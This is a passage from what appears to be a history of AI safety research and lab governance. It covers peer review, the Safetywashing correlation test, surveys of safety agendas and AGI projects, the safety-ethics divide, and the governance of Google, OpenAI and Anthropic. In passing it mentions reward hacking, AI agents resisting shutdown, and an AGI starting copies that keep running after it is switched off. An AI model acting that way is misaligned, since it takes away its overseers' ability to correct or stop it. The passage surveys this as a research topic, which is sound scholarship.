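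Acceptance by a leading conference shows that a few specialists found a paper novel and technically sound, but another group might have judged it differently. In 2014 the NeurIPS organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run the experiment, found in 2021 that reviewers' scores for accepted papers did not predict how often those papers were cited.

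Conferences also favor safety research that has results to report, so a list of unsolved problems or a proposal that nobody can yet test is hard to publish at one. "Concrete Problems", "AI Safety Gridworlds" and "AI safety via debate" were among the most influential papers of the period, and they appeared online rather than at a conference. Counting accepted papers would therefore miss much of the work that gave the field its direction.

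Donors could also consult an annual review of AI safety research, begun in 2016 by a writer using the name Larks, which compared what each organisation had produced with what it had spent. The reviews were independent of the organisations, and Larks took care to discount weak evidence. In 2017, for example, Larks gave little weight to an FHI researcher's decision to donate to MIRI, because donating to his own employer would have been inappropriate. But one reader could not check every proof or repeat every experiment, and the method worked badly for organisations that kept their research private.

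Technical standards almost certainly rose. In 2014 the field had very few experiments. By 2018 researchers were training agents, comparing their methods with others, and providing tests that outsiders could run. It is harder to tell whether the research had become better at reducing danger. Citations mostly measure attention. Commercial use can also be misleading, because companies would have adopted learning from human feedback even if it had no effect on the risks that worried its inventors.

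A better test is whether researchers identified a problem before it appeared in practice. Early researchers did well on this test, since they described side effects and reward hacking before these became everyday problems, but they were less successful at finding solutions.

### When a safety score measures capability

In 2017 Open Philanthropy worried that researchers were relabelling their existing work as safety research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues looked for a similar problem in safety tests by asking whether scores rise simply because models become more capable.

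They first took many models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into a single capability score for each model. They then measured how closely each safety test ranked the models in the same order. For n models, if d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on a test of truthfulness. Two models have swapped places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. With a correlation this high, a company could improve its truthfulness score by training a larger model, without doing any safety research, and advertise the result as progress on safety.

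Ren and colleagues found that scores on several popular tests, including one of truthfulness and one of moral judgement, correlated highly with how capable the models were. More capable models scored as more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

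A property can matter for safety even if it improves as models become more capable. A medical model that makes fewer mistakes is safer, whatever the reason. But the recommendation is about where a small field should spend its time, and companies will usually fix mistakes that lose them customers.

A second objection is that companies may give their most capable models the most safety training, so a high correlation could partly reflect successful safety work. Ren and colleagues analysed models without chat training separately, which reduces this problem. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good either, since a test that gave models random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

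The rule also works poorly for research that improves both safety and capability, such as learning from human feedback. The correlation is therefore more useful for questioning a claim of progress than for choosing what to study.

Leike and colleagues had drawn much the same distinction in 2017, when they separated the gridworld failures that a better learner would avoid from those that would persist. Several of the problems that early researchers chose, including reward hacking, still occur in far more capable systems.

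## Surveys of the field from 2017 onward

By 2018 AI safety had half a dozen research agendas, which often used different names for similar problems. In May that year Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University brought the agendas together in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. It appeared at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, whereas Sotala and Yampolskiy's earlier survey had come out in a physics journal. Other researchers were starting to count instead, first the projects trying to build AGI and then the papers about making AI safe.

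### Seven recurring problems

Everitt and colleagues compared the Future of Life Institute's priorities document, MIRI's two agendas, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (which they credited to OpenAI and others), DeepMind's gridworlds paper, and a 2017 agenda by Ion Stoica and colleagues at Berkeley. They remarked that the connection to AGI had "all but vanished" in the Berkeley agenda. They inferred agendas for FHI, Russell's centre and their own university from recent papers.

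Seven groups of problems kept coming up:

| Problem | The question | Agendas named as examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value specification | How can people give an AGI the right goals? | MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Reliability | Will it keep pursuing those goals? | MIRI, DeepMind |
| Corrigibility | Will it help people to fix their mistakes? | MIRI, DeepMind |
| Security | Can it withstand attackers and hostile surroundings? | Berkeley, DeepMind |
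| Safe learning | Can it avoid fatal mistakes while it learns? | DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley |
| Intelligibility | Can people understand its decisions? | Berkeley, MIRI |
| Societal consequences | What will it do to law, work, politics and war? | Future of Life Institute |

Research agendas could use very different names for related problems, as they did for reliability. MIRI called it "highly reliable agent design" and worked on proofs that a machine could trust a more intelligent successor. DeepMind called it "self-modification" and built a gridworld in which an agent can drink whisky and lose control of its movements. Both organizations were asking whether an agent will still pursue its goals after it has changed itself. But the new update rule that kept DeepMind's agent from drinking the whisky does not help with the obstacle that Gödel's theorem poses for MIRI's proofs. The seven groups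 are therefore more useful for finding related work than for judging whether progress on one problem counts as progress on another in the same group.

The review also made some older arguments more precise. Everitt and three co-authors had shown in 2016 that Omohundro's argument that an agent can be expected to protect its goals depends on three assumptions. The agent must judge possible futures by its current goals, it must be able to predict how changing itself would change its behaviour, and its goals must not favour the change. Many learning agents of the time, including those that used Q-learning, violated at least one of these assumptions.

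One problem that Everitt and colleagues thought neglected was that an AGI might start copies of itself to help with a task, and switching off the original would leave the copies running. One of the stranger proposed remedies was to keep all of a machine's rewards between −1 and 0. If being dead counts as 0, the machine does best by ceasing to exist. A system too limited to destroy itself would keep working, but one that became clever enough to do so would remove itself before it became dangerous. This result is about AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter invented and no computer can run, so nobody should expect to use the remedy in a real system.

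### What had changed since the first survey

By 2018 the balance between Sotala and Yampolskiy's three kinds of proposal (social measures, outside constraints and safe designs) was very different.

| Change | Topic | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Safe learning and intelligibility | No headings of their own | A heading each, with experiments on neural networks |
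| Grew | Learning what people value | One design among many | The longest part of the chapter on solutions |
| Grew | Corrigibility | Mainly Armstrong's indifference proposal | Four approaches under its own heading |
| Shrank | Confinement and oracles | Favoured for the medium term | Two paragraphs under "Other" |
| Shrank | Social and legal measures | One of three main categories | One section, mostly on existing AI policy |
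| Disappeared | Merging people with machines | Favoured for the medium term | Absent |
| Disappeared | Giving up the technology | Discussed and rejected | Absent |

The biggest reversal concerns reinforcement learning. Sotala and Yampolskiy had little hope for it, but Everitt and colleagues called it the most promising framework for developing AGI. They still worried about reward hacking and listed several ways an agent might corrupt its own reward. But deep learning had made reinforcement learning look like the method people would use, so safety researchers had to work with it, whatever they thought of it.

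Some topics, such as safe learning, only made sense once there were agents to train. A standard deep learning agent makes something like a million catastrophic mistakes in training, such as jumping off a cliff, which do no harm in a video game. In 2017 William Saunders and colleagues had a person label dangerous actions, trained a second network on those labels, and let it override the agent. The second network prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and a significant fraction in more complex ones.

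Some topics also received less space even though no one had refuted them. Everitt and colleagues gave confinement two paragraphs, but still thought it might be useful for more limited AGIs. Work on regulation was moving into a separate literature on AI governance, and they wrote that public policy specifically on AGI could be said not to exist. Their choice of material also reflects their own interests, since much of it builds on AIXI.

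### Who was trying to build AGI?

Seth Baum, who had questioned Amodei about "Concrete Problems" in 2016, wanted to know what the people building AGI were doing about safety. For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), he tried to find every active project. He searched 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's specialist journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists, Google and Google Scholar. He used only public information.

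Baum found 45 projects in 30 countries. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank that published his survey, most were not active on safety, though companies were more likely to be than universities. Companies tended to describe their goal as benefiting humanity, while academics tended to describe theirs as advancing knowledge.

Baum called a project "active" if it made dedicated efforts on AGI safety. The other labels were "moderate" for projects that only acknowledged the issue, "dismissive" for those that argued the concerns were mistaken, and "unspecified" where Baum could not tell. "Not active" therefore covers projects that said nothing about safety as well as those that rejected the concerns.

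Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the survey in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They found 72 active projects, most of which still did no active work on safety. They also found that at least 70 projects had existed in 2017, so the first survey had missed more than a third of them.

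Adding the missing projects changed the figures more than the three years did. Of the original 45 projects, 20 were based in universities and 11 in private companies. The corrected figures for 2017 were 21 and 32. Baum had concluded that university review boards, like those Yampolskiy proposed, could play an important part in overseeing AGI research. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought such boards still had a role, but a smaller one.

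Neither count measures danger well, because both give one programmer's GitHub project the same weight as DeepMind. The largest projects had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest. Fitzgerald and colleagues listed four as the largest: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two attempts in Lausanne to simulate the brain. DeepMind and OpenAI both had safety teams and were working together on safety research. Most of the projects that ignored safety probably had very little chance of building AGI.

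The surveys also left out deep learning groups that did not say they were trying to build AGI, because there were far too many to examine one by one. But a group could contribute a great deal to AGI without stating it as a goal.

### Counting papers

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, instead counted publications. They chose 11 topics, from reward hacking and interruptibility to fairness, privacy, ethics and policy. For each, they wrote a query for Scopus, a database of academic publications, and refined it until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They then ran the same queries on Web of Science and Google Scholar, and kept papers from 1985 to 2019.

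Surveys of the field showed a significant increase in AI safety research since 2015. Work on interpretability, which tries to make a system's decisions understandable, accounted for the largest share of the growth. Hardly anyone had published on AI policy before 2018. Interruptibility and reward hacking were still very small topics, although they were prominent in the research agendas.

A rising count of papers does not show that researchers cared more about safety, because machine learning as a whole was growing quickly over the same years. Juric and colleagues acknowledged that the number of places to publish had also grown. Their 90% figure refers to the share of returned papers that were relevant, so a query that returned 100 papers, 90 of them relevant, could still have missed 900 other relevant ones. They left out verification because they couldn't find a query that gave clean results.

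Juric and colleagues also defined AI safety extremely broadly. The keyword "fuzzy systems", an older technique with little connection to the problems on MIRI's or OpenAI's lists, appears on 929 of the papers. The journal with the most papers on technical safety was *Expert Systems with Applications*. The researchers pointed out that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only on blogs or as preprints, and that MIRI kept most of its results private. Their figures are reasonable evidence that academic interest in explainable and robust AI grew rapidly after 2015, but poor evidence about research on AGI.

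### Did agent foundations disappear?

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro and dated November, is a much newer and better designed count. It covers 69,290 papers that ten major conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and sorted the paper by main subject. The count reports safety papers as a share of all accepted papers, which largely corrects for the conferences' growth. That share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

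Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but the number of agent foundations papers at these conferences barely changed. There were 34 safety papers in 2020, so 17.6% is six papers, and 1,282 in 2025, so 0.6% is about eight. The share fell because the number of other safety papers grew, so the drop does not show that MIRI's original programme collapsed. Silva and Oduro mark the shares as unstable in any year with fewer than 50 safety papers.

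These conferences were never the usual place to publish agent foundations work. A short version of "Logical Induction", MIRI's best-known result, appeared in 2017 in a theoretical computer science series that is not among the ten. The count also leaves out workshops, journals and preprints. It is fair to conclude that agent foundations did not share in the boom, but this sample can't show whether fewer people work on it than in 2016.

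Most researchers went into work on language models. Interpretability accounts for 35% of the safety papers from all six years, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) for 19%, and training models to behave as intended for 18%. In the 2018 review's categories, intelligibility, security and value specification flourished, while only a handful of people worked on reliability in MIRI's sense.

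All such figures depend on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition that covers highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader one that includes the general robustness of machine learning. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, but their own method classed only 27% of them that way. Agreement was much higher for ethics, at 81%.

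Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, describe how "AI safety" began as a name for the control of future AGI and came to cover almost any harm from AI, including deliberate misuse. They would keep "safety" for unintended harm and use "security" for protection against attackers. On their definitions, much of the red-teaming in Silva and Oduro's count would not be safety research.

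### The division between safety and ethics

Of the agendas in the 2018 review, only the Future of Life Institute's covered AI's consequences for society. Another research community, usually called AI ethics, was already working on many of these. It studies harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions, mostly in systems already in use.

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. They took 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, classified authors by the vocabulary of their papers, and looked at who had written with whom. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, significantly more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Collaboration between the camps depended heavily on a few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors from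 the network, the share within one camp rose to 89.7%.

The division is real, but the 83.1% figure makes it look cleaner than it is. Roytburg and Miller classed just over half of the authors with two or more papers as mixed because those authors had used terms from both fields. A single stray keyword could be enough to class an author as mixed, which exaggerates the overlap. Any two specialities will also be separate to some degree, so finding more separation than random labels would produce does not show that these two are unusually far apart.

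Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the field's culture in *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023). According to Silva and Oduro's summary, people in the field share a commitment to preventing long-term and catastrophic risks, as well as methods and overlapping sources of money. The community grew up mainly outside universities and has its own vocabulary and reading list. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites Ahmed's group among scholars who argue that the field's ties to effective altruism made its members think alike and shut out other voices. Those close ties probably also helped the field survive when it was tiny and hardly anyone else would fund or publish its work.

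#### The case from ethics

Critics of AI safety argue that it draws money, talent and attention away from people AI is already harming, and that if society must deal with a speculative catastrophe first, these people will never get justice. Researchers have documented such harms in a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care, and in face-analysis software whose error rates varied by race and sex.

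Silva and Oduro found that only 11% of the safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities. Part of the gap results from their instructions to the model, which were to class most work on social bias as ethics. They checked the wording separately and found that only three of 254 papers focused on race described the harm in the language of safety. Some of those papers were about safety measures that had gone wrong, such as filters for toxic language that harmed speakers of African American English. This is unintended harm from an AI system, so it seems to belong within AI safety.

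Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further and trace the ideas behind AI safety to the eugenics movement. This history may explain some of the field's blind spots, but whether a capable machine would resist being switched off does not depend on who first worried about it.

#### The case from safety

Geoffrey Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that machines replacing humanity would be "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark similarly argued that no other problem will matter once everyone is extinct. This is true, but it settles what to work on only for someone who thinks that extinction is reasonably likely and that research can make it less likely.

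Roytburg and Miller describe a more practical complaint from engineers that work on ethics often ends in demands for justice or inclusion that nobody can turn into a change to a model. This criticism is sometimes fair, but it is also partly a complaint that the remedy lies with companies and governments instead of engineers, which may be true.

The publication figures don't support the strongest version of the distraction argument. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5% and 7% of all accepted papers, even though safety overtook ethics in 2025. Ethics did lose ground at the machine learning and language conferences. Most safety papers don't deal with distant catastrophes either. Only 28 of the 2,182 are about control, deceptive models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, partly because AI companies publish much of that work themselves. But the argument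 was always about money and political attention too, which paper counts don't measure.

#### Research on people

The two communities also differ over what counts as evidence. About 1% of the safety papers include a study of people, compared with about 10% of the ethics papers. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from both sides and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value research on people less and worked with other disciplines less often. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference meant to bring the two sides together, so the sample probably leaves out the researchers least interested in working with the other side.

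This gap should worry safety researchers even if they reject all their critics' other arguments. Methods such as debate and learning from human feedback rely on human judges, and testing how far those judges can be trusted requires experiments on people.

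## What became of the laboratories' safety commitments, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Google was using AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, under a contract called Project Maven. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, recalls that staff signed petitions, several people resigned, and Google chose not to renew the contract. Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms. Unlike the ban DeepMind's founders had won in 2014, this promise was public and covered the whole company, though it allowed other military work. Google had made the promise unilaterally and needed no one else's agreement to withdraw it.

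### A council that lasted nine days

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on applying its AI principles. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns, and Kay Coles James, who ran the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year. Piper's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) reported that it would have considered military uses of AI, among other subjects. The council could only advise, and 9to5Google reported that Google's own senior experts and executives would still handle the hardest cases.

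BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reported that within a week one member had declined the invitation and staff had petitioned against another. They objected to James's views on transgender people and immigration. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had met. Joanna Bryson, one of the eight members, said in KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that she didn't think Google had wanted the council only for show. The same article included a call for Google to adopt binding principles with external oversight.

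### The end of Google's military limits

Google could still change its principles by itself, and on 4 February 2025 it removed the promises about weapons and surveillance. In the accompanying post, quoted by Fortune (2025), Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that like-minded companies and governments should work together. Manyika, by then a senior vice president at Google, had been an outside fellow of DeepMind's ethics unit in 2017. The new text, which SiliconANGLE (2025) compared with the old, commits Google to "appropriate human oversight" and to widely accepted principles of international law. Outsiders could have checked whether Google was building weapons much more easily than they can check whether its oversight is "appropriate".

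Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged this in court. OpenAI and xAI accepted terms similar to those Anthropic had rejected.

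Google signed on 27 April. A spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) that it had amended its Pentagon contract. The detailed terms come from The Information, whose report Reuters could not verify, according to The Jerusalem Post:

- The government may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", including classified work.
- Both sides agree that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.
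- Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions about operations.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Lawyers who spoke to Fortune said the second term imposes no enforceable duty on the Pentagon, although it sounds like a limit. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract nonetheless seemed to guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance. OpenAI also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

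Google said it was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Nearly 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal, rising to about 1,000 by early May, but this time Google did not back down. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened staff and that the company had shut the internal social network and many of the mailing lists they once used to organise. Google could also point out that its rivals had already agreed.

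Hassabis described the 2014 terms as ruling out military and intelligence uses of anything DeepMind developed. That promise no longer holds, because the Pentagon can now use Gemini, which Google DeepMind builds, for classified work. It is less clear whether Google DeepMind has broken a pledge it signed in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. A researcher there told Fortune that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone, and was more worried about the precedent. Google also withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop swarms of autonomous drones.

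### Alex Turner's proposal and resignation

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent the deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes the 25-page alternative he wrote during his holidays. It would have required human control over each use of force and stopped the military from using Google's AI to profile people not already under investigation.

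Turner proposed a review body of seven senior staff, with two seats for Google's cloud business, to advise on military contracts. It could delay a contract by at most ten days. Google's leaders could overrule it, but AI staff would learn of this in a yearly report. To dissolve it, the leaders would have to give notice and disclose any problems it had found that Google had not yet fixed. Turner thought Google had quietly removed its principles, and he wanted to make safeguards hard to remove that way.

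Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, and Turner says he never got their assessment. Turner had also hoped that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, would threaten to leave. Dean had signed the 2018 weapons pledge and a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner found out about the deal late at night from a group chat and left the company on 9 June.

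He gives only his side of events, and he acknowledges that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. He does not know what Dean or Hassabis said to Google's chief executive. But others supported his complaint about secrecy. According to Business Today (2026), René Mayrhofer, a Google director who also resigned, said nobody had debated or communicated the deal within the company.

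Turner's design had its own weakness, because the chief scientist would have appointed the review body. On 5 August Dean announced that he was leaving to start a company, so the review body would have lost its main protector within months. He did not publicly connect his departure with the Pentagon. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Hassabis gave up his post as chief executive of Google DeepMind the same day to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

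### OpenAI takes investors

OpenAI's need for money put pressure on its commitments. In March 2019, 11 months after publishing its Charter, it set up a company that could take investment, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Any return above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company.

Only a minority of OpenAI's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI repeated that it was willing to merge with a safety-conscious rival to avoid a race.

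This was a much stronger arrangement than DeepMind's founders ever got. The nonprofit's directors legally controlled the company, and its investors had agreed to that in writing. But the directors still answered to nobody, and they now had to oversee a company that needed billions of dollars from investors who hoped to profit.

In late 2020 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. The group included Jack Clark and Chris Olah, who had written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Amodei. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier's *How to design an AI ethics board* cites reports that they left because of disagreements over OpenAI's commercial strategy. They distrusted OpenAI's direction, much as OpenAI's own founders had distrusted DeepMind's owner. Starting a new laboratory gave each group more control over safety in its own work, but it also added a competitor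 to the field.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them but gave the public few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned after five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board.

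Former directors testified in 2026 that they had acted because of a pattern in Altman's behaviour concerning "his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Altman replied "I believe so" when asked whether he was completely trustworthy.

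The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it. But OpenAI could not run without its staff, many of whom stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. The board was asking people to give up a great deal and might have done better if it had told them why. It was also poorly informed. Toner later said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

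The dismissal shows that a board may need more than the legal right to overrule a chief executive. The dispute was not about whether to release a particular model, so it leaves open what would happen if a board blocked a dangerous one.

### One fifth of the computing power

Four months before the dismissal, OpenAI had started a "Superalignment" team to work out how to align superintelligence. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, who had previously worked at DeepMind on learning from human judgement.

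The promise was unusual because it included a number, but it was smaller than it sounded because it was based on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company was growing quickly. If its total computing power had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been 2.5% of the total after three years.

OpenAI apparently did not keep even this promise. People familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that the team never got close to 20%, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike had resigned that month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and went to Anthropic. OpenAI closed the team less than a year after announcing it.

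Later that May, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was initially one of its leaders, so he helped oversee his own decisions. In *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board*, Peters described the retired general Paul Nakasone joining a "Sam Altman-led" safety team that June. Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* describes the committee as having final authority over the release of new models. This is close to the rule Altman proposed in 2015 but left out of the bylaws. The committee works mostly in private, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strict it is.

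### The 2025 restructuring

In September 2024, news broke that Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit board, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI argued that it had to restructure to raise enough money. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware could each have blocked the plan. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, as Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reported.

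OpenAI completed a revised plan that October. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion when the deal closed. Microsoft owns roughly 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest.

OpenAI no longer caps its investors' profits. If it eventually produced $10 trillion for its owners, and the old caps had limited investors to $1 trillion of that, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion. Its 26% stake would now give it $2.6 trillion. If OpenAI produced only $1 trillion, investors could have taken all of it under the caps, whereas the nonprofit would now get $260 billion. The nonprofit can also earn extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It therefore gave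 up much of its claim on an enormous success in return for a share of a more ordinary one. The caps were meant for the enormous success that OpenAI expects AGI to bring.

The Foundation's control also depends on directors who would have to overrule decisions they had made on the company's board. When the company was restructured, all the Foundation's directors joined that board too, except Kolter, who attends its meetings without a vote. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of learning from human preferences, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would not have a vote on the company's. If the other newer directors sit on both, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also help to run the company they are supposed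 to oversee.

### What the Musk trial settled

Musk's lawsuit reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of enriching themselves by abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of the restructuring and the removal of both men. OpenAI said he was trying to hurt a competitor.

Some of the evidence concerned the 2017 dispute over who would control the company. Altman testified that Musk had said he wanted control only at first, but would not sign a contract saying so. He also recalled that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, but his account fits the written terms of 2017, which did not oblige Musk to give up control.

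After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors rejected Musk's claims in about two hours. They found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises, according to Fortune (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

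OpenAI therefore won without a court ruling on what its founding promises had required. The attorneys general got more from OpenAI through negotiation than Musk did in court, because they could stop the restructuring before it happened, while he sued over changes that OpenAI had begun years earlier.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and chose a different governance structure for their own company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, starting with one and rising in stages to a majority of the board.

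Anthropic's trustees do not approve individual models. If they thought the company was becoming reckless, they would have to replace directors, who could then replace the managers. This is slower than a veto, but it avoids a problem OpenAI had in 2023, when one small board had to watch the company, judge its chief executive and run the nonprofit. The trustees choose their own successors, and Anthropic has to give them notice of certain major decisions. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so investors could in principle remove this safeguard.

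The trust has appointed directors including Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Neither is known mainly for work on AI safety. Christiano was one of the first five trustees, so he has helped to oversee two rival laboratories. He left the trust in 2024 to work for the US government.

There is no public sign that the trustees have overruled Anthropic's managers. Commenters on Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* disagreed about whether the trust explained Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. One credited Anthropic's legal mission and independent trustees. Another replied that a company can always find loopholes in such a structure if it wants to. The refusal shows that Anthropic's managers were willing to accept a large loss to keep a stated limit, but it did not test the trust, because the managers made the decision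 themselves.

### How the boards compare

Schuett and colleagues published their guide to designing AI ethics boards in 2023. Four of the design choices they discuss are particularly useful for distinguishing the bodies in this history. The guide covers boards that sit alongside a company's directors, so it applies less closely to OpenAI's nonprofit board. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, was the only ethics board they knew of that could make binding decisions.

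| Body | Legal form | Who appoints members | Access to information | Power to block a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety board, 2015 | Internal, by Hassabis's account | Google and DeepMind | Heard DeepMind's confidential plans | None known |
| Google's council, 2019 | Outside advisers | Google | Whatever Google chose to share | None |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2019 to 2025 | Board of the nonprofit that controlled the company | The board itself | Depended heavily on managers | Yes, and could dismiss the chief executive |
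| OpenAI's safety committee, since 2024 | Committee of the nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board | Works inside OpenAI | Yes, over releases |
| Anthropic's trust | Separate trust | The trustees, after the first five | Notice of certain major decisions | Indirect, by electing directors |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Separate company, funded through a trust | Meta at first, then with the board's own committee | Depends partly on Meta | Yes, over individual posts |

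Schuett and colleagues point out that these choices involve trade-offs. An internal board can learn more about a company, but managers can disband it. An outside board is more independent and can bind the company by contract, but it has to rely on what the company tells it. Even a binding contract has limits, because a company can break it and pay damages, and one close to building AGI might be willing to do so.

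Internal committees can still help with ordinary decisions. Schuett and colleagues credit one at DeepMind with a key role in how the company released AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, though that decision did not require DeepMind to give up a product its owner was determined to sell.

A board also depends on good members, who can resign. When the police equipment company Axon announced plans for taser-armed drones without consulting its ethics board, nine of the board's 11 members resigned. Resigning draws attention to a decision but removes the people most likely to oppose the next one. Schuett and colleagues concluded that binding boards would probably be more effective, that few companies would accept one, and that any board is best treated as one of several layers of protection.

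### Trust, binding rules or law

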